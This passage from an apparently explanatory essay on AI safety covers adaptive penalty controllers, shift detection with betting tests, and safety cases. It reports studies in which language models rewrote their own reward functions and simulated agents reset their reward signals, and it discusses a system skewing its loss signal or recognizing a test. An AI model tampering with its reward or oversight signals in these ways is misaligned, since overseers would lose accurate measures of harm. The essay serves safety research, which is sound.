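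An adaptive scheme can create a similar incentive, because recorded losses tighten the limits on the system. With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 5%, leaving one loss unrecorded makes λ 0.1 lower than it would otherwise be, the same reduction as 20 harmless steps. Overman and Bayati's rule picks the best action for the current step, so it doesn't reward influencing later values of λ. But an AI model supplies the usefulness scores, and if that model plans ahead, its scores could favor actions that keep recorded losses low.

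Everitt and colleagues analyze a system's incentives to influence its reward process, using diagrams in which arrows show what can affect what. If no chain of arrows leads from the system's actions through some part of that process to its reward, the system has no incentive to influence that part. If there is a chain, an incentive is possible but not certain. In an adaptive scheme, the system's actions have to affect the loss signal, because the signal measures their results. The designer would need to show that the actions affect the signal only through real outcomes, which is difficult when the people or models who judge the outcomes also read what the system writes.

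As one remedy, Everitt and colleagues discuss having the system judge its plans by its current reward function, so that changing the function later brings no benefit. A designer could similarly have the system score plans as if λ would never change.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is real. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions without having been trained to do so. This happened in less than 1% of held-out trials, but further training didn't eliminate it. The review treats the evidence as weak because the training was so artificial.

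A designer can test for this by keeping a second record of outcomes where the system can't reach it and comparing the two records. Counting suspicious actions may not be enough. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), simulated agents learned a simple task in all 20 training runs, but in only four of 20 when they had an extra action that reset their own reward signal. Late in training, the agents with the extra action used it in about 8% of steps, less often than if they had chosen actions at random. The damage was obvious only from their poor performance on the task.

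If the two records match, the system didn't interfere during the test. It may have lacked the ability, or recognized the test.

### Whether new cases resemble old ones

The controller's bound on average loss holds for any sequence of cases. The sweep results and the measured catch rate may not hold if the cases change, so the designer needs to know when that happens.

Repeating an ordinary statistical test every day doesn't work, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a test designed to give false alarms 10% of the time. When they repeated it after each new observation, the rate soon passed 10%.

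Tests based on betting let the designer check for a change as often as they like while limiting the chance of a false alarm. The designer starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. If it is true, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, by a result called Ville's inequality. Statisticians call the amount of money an e-value.

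Suppose a system failed in 1% of cases during testing, and the designer wants to detect a rise to 5%. The designer can bet on the higher rate, starting with one unit of money and setting an alarm to go off when it reaches 20. Each failure multiplies the money by 5 (5% divided by 1%), and each success multiplies it by about 0.96 (95% divided by 99%). If the rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is exactly 1. Three failures in 40 cases would turn the one unit into about 27 and set off the alarm. If the rate has risen to 5%, an alarm typically takes about 73 cases. But if it has only doubled to 2%, the bet loses money in the long run and may never set off an alarm. The designer can reduce this problem by dividing the starting money among bets on several possible rates.

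A long safe period also makes this test slow. After 1,000 cases at 1%, the money has typically shrunk to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of a unit, and detecting a rise to 5% takes about 670 more cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard solution, which is to start a new test at every case and respond to the first alarm from any of them. With the alarm level at 20, this guarantees an average of only 20 cases before a false alarm. Raising the level to 10,000 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 cases, and detecting the rise to 5% then takes up to about 220 cases.

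These tests require knowing which cases failed, and that information often arrives late. Conformal test martingales don't need it, because they give each new case a p-value based on how unusual it looks compared with earlier cases. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) explains that these p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed. One possible bet multiplies the money by 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. Unusual cases get low p-values, so a run of them makes the money grow. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) cautions that the limit on false alarms applies only if the p-values produce valid bets at every step.

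An adaptive system can also set off this alarm itself, because changing λ changes the situations it encounters. *WATCH* (2025) uses a weighted version of the test that can adjust to some changes in the inputs.

An alarm about unusual inputs can go off when harm hasn't increased, and it can miss an increase in harm when the inputs look the same. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore prefer to track losses and ignore changes that don't raise them by more than a chosen tolerance. In one of their experiments, shifting the position of handwritten digits was the only change they tried that consistently hurt the classifier, though it looked harmless to a human eye.

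In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a different monitor, which compared a safety classifier's recent scores with earlier ones. It detected about 87% of artificial changes, after an average delay of 40 cases. Without recalibration, false alarms became 5.4 times as common on mixed traffic like that of a real product. Most of the changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, so the results don't show whether the monitor would detect a drop in the classifier's accuracy.

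### Whether the controller reacts fast enough

A designer can simulate a sudden change and count the harms before the controller recovers. Suppose λ has settled at 2, then a new harmful action becomes available, and the system will keep taking it until λ reaches 20. With a step size of 0.1 and a 5% target, each harm raises λ by 0.095, so the system takes the action 190 times in a row. With a step size of 1, it takes the action 19 times.

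Overman and Bayati ran a milder test on their coding tasks. The chance that the most thorough patch had a planted vulnerability jumped from 20% to 80% after 100 tasks, then fell back after another 100. They compared the controller with a majority vote of the overseers, and refitted the vote's threshold to all past results after each task. Both had a 5% target.

| Chance of a planted vulnerability | Harm rate with the controller | Harm rate with the majority vote |
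|---|---|---|
| 20% (tasks 1–100) | 6.7% | 8.8% |
| 80% (tasks 101–200) | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| 20% (tasks 201–300) | 3.8% | 4.6% |

The controller did much better, but this test was fairly easy. Vulnerabilities became more common without becoming harder for the overseers to recognize, so λ didn't have to rise nearly as far as in the example above. A tougher test would also introduce vulnerabilities that the overseers barely notice.

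Whether the delay is acceptable depends on how bad each harm can be. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to systems that developers keep retraining. A setting is low-stakes in this sense if the most harm a single decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next update, is small compared with everything at stake. If each of the 190 harms costs at most $100, the total is at most $19,000, which a large company might accept. If one of them could destroy the company, no step size would make the scheme adapt fast enough.

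### Test beds where true value is known

All of these tests are easier when the experimenter knows the true value of every outcome. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) defines a true reward and a flawed one for each task, and counts an answer as reward hacking if the flawed reward is higher than the true one. It trains one model on each reward, so the experimenter can trace differences between the two models to the flaw. Gold reward models and planted vulnerabilities serve a similar purpose.

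A test bed like this can reveal a faulty controller quickly and without harming anyone. A controller that can't stay near its target when every loss is labeled correctly is unlikely to do better in use. But the experimenter can only include harms that somebody has thought of. The "true" reward may also be incomplete, for example if it is a set of software tests that doesn't check for security flaws.

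Planted harms may also differ from natural ones. Overman and Bayati asked Claude Opus 4.6 to design vulnerabilities that would look like plausible programming choices, which is better than planting obvious ones, but they say their experiment can't replace measurements of what happens after deployment.

### Stating the parameter in a safety case

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step that a system is safe enough for a particular use and gives evidence for each step. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that the argument must be about outcomes, so saying that the system has an adaptive controller isn't enough.

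*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for claims that depend on numerical limits. The developer states each limit, shows that the system meets it and explains why the limit was chosen. The explanation is easy to neglect. In one of the paper's brief examples, a system is acceptable because its risk score of 0.18 is below the organization's limit of 0.25, but the example doesn't explain why that limit was chosen.

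*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which covers hacking ability, includes a separate claim that its test thresholds are adequate. Evaluators support this claim by measuring how well people with different levels of skill do on the same tests. The template also lists "defeaters", or reasons a claim might fail, such as evaluators under commercial pressure choosing tasks the system is bad at.

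For systems that keep changing, Lee, Zhu and colleagues suggest tracking safety indicators and declaring acceptable bounds for them in advance. This suits an adaptive scheme, where λ keeps changing and the developer can't certify any single value. λ can be one of the indicators. If it never had to exceed 20 in testing but reaches 60 in use, the overseers are probably failing to recognize something.

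The table outlines a case for the claim that at most 5% of a system's actions cause harm in the long run. The controller has a target of 2% and starts at λ = 100.

| Claim | Unknown it depends on | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system does no harm at λ = 100 | How clearly the overseers distinguish the harm they recognize worst | A sweep on held-out cases found no harm above λ = 20 | A new kind of harm that looks like the baseline |
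| The loss signal catches at least 40% of harms | The true catch rate | It caught 50 of 100 planted harms | Natural harms are harder to spot |
| The system doesn't influence the signal | Its ability and incentive to do so | A protected second record matches the first | The system recognized the test |
| Current cases resemble the tested ones | How fast conditions change | A betting test with an alarm at 10,000 | Harm increases but few people report it |
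| Harm from a sudden change is tolerable | The largest change that will occur, and the worst single harm | Simulated changes | A larger change, or an irreversible harm |

The 5% comes from dividing the 2% target by the 40% catch rate. If the catch rate is really 20%, the system could cause harm in 10% of its actions while every indicator looks normal.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a case with a similar structure. Its claims are that training leaves the system with a low error rate, that further training keeps the rate below ε during deployment, and that the deployment can tolerate an error rate of ε. They don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet. One of their open questions is what level of consistent error in human judgment is "low enough".

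### The regress objection

A critic could say that an adaptive scheme only replaces one guess with others. The designer no longer picks λ, but still has to pick a target, a step size, the number of planted harms, an alarm level, a tolerance and the size of the simulated change. Each of those choices could be wrong, and checking them would require more thresholds. *Safety case template for frontier AI* avoids a numerical limit on overall risk for a related reason. Such a limit would suggest more rigor than anyone can currently achieve.

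Defenders can reply that the new numbers are easier to justify. The target is the amount of harm people will accept, which they have to decide under any scheme. The alarm level sets how often false alarms occur, and its guarantee holds whatever kind of change happens. Researchers are also removing some of the choices. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026), for example, uses parameter-free conformal tests. A designer can measure the catch rate by planting harms, but can't easily measure how highly a proxy will score an exploit that nobody has found. Mistakes in the new numbers also often do less damage. If the catch rate is half what the designer believed, the true harm rate doubles, whereas a similar mistake about an exploit's proxy score can multiply the exploit's odds thousands of times under a KL penalty.

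This reply is good for harms that are frequent, visible and limited in size, such as ordinary bugs or rude answers. The designer sees enough of them to measure the catch rate and correct the target within weeks. The reply is much weaker for rare and severe harms. The designer cannot use planted harms to measure how well the signal catches a kind that nobody has imagined, or use simulations to find out how bad the worst single action could be. The designer still has to guess about the same sort of unknown that made λ hard to set.
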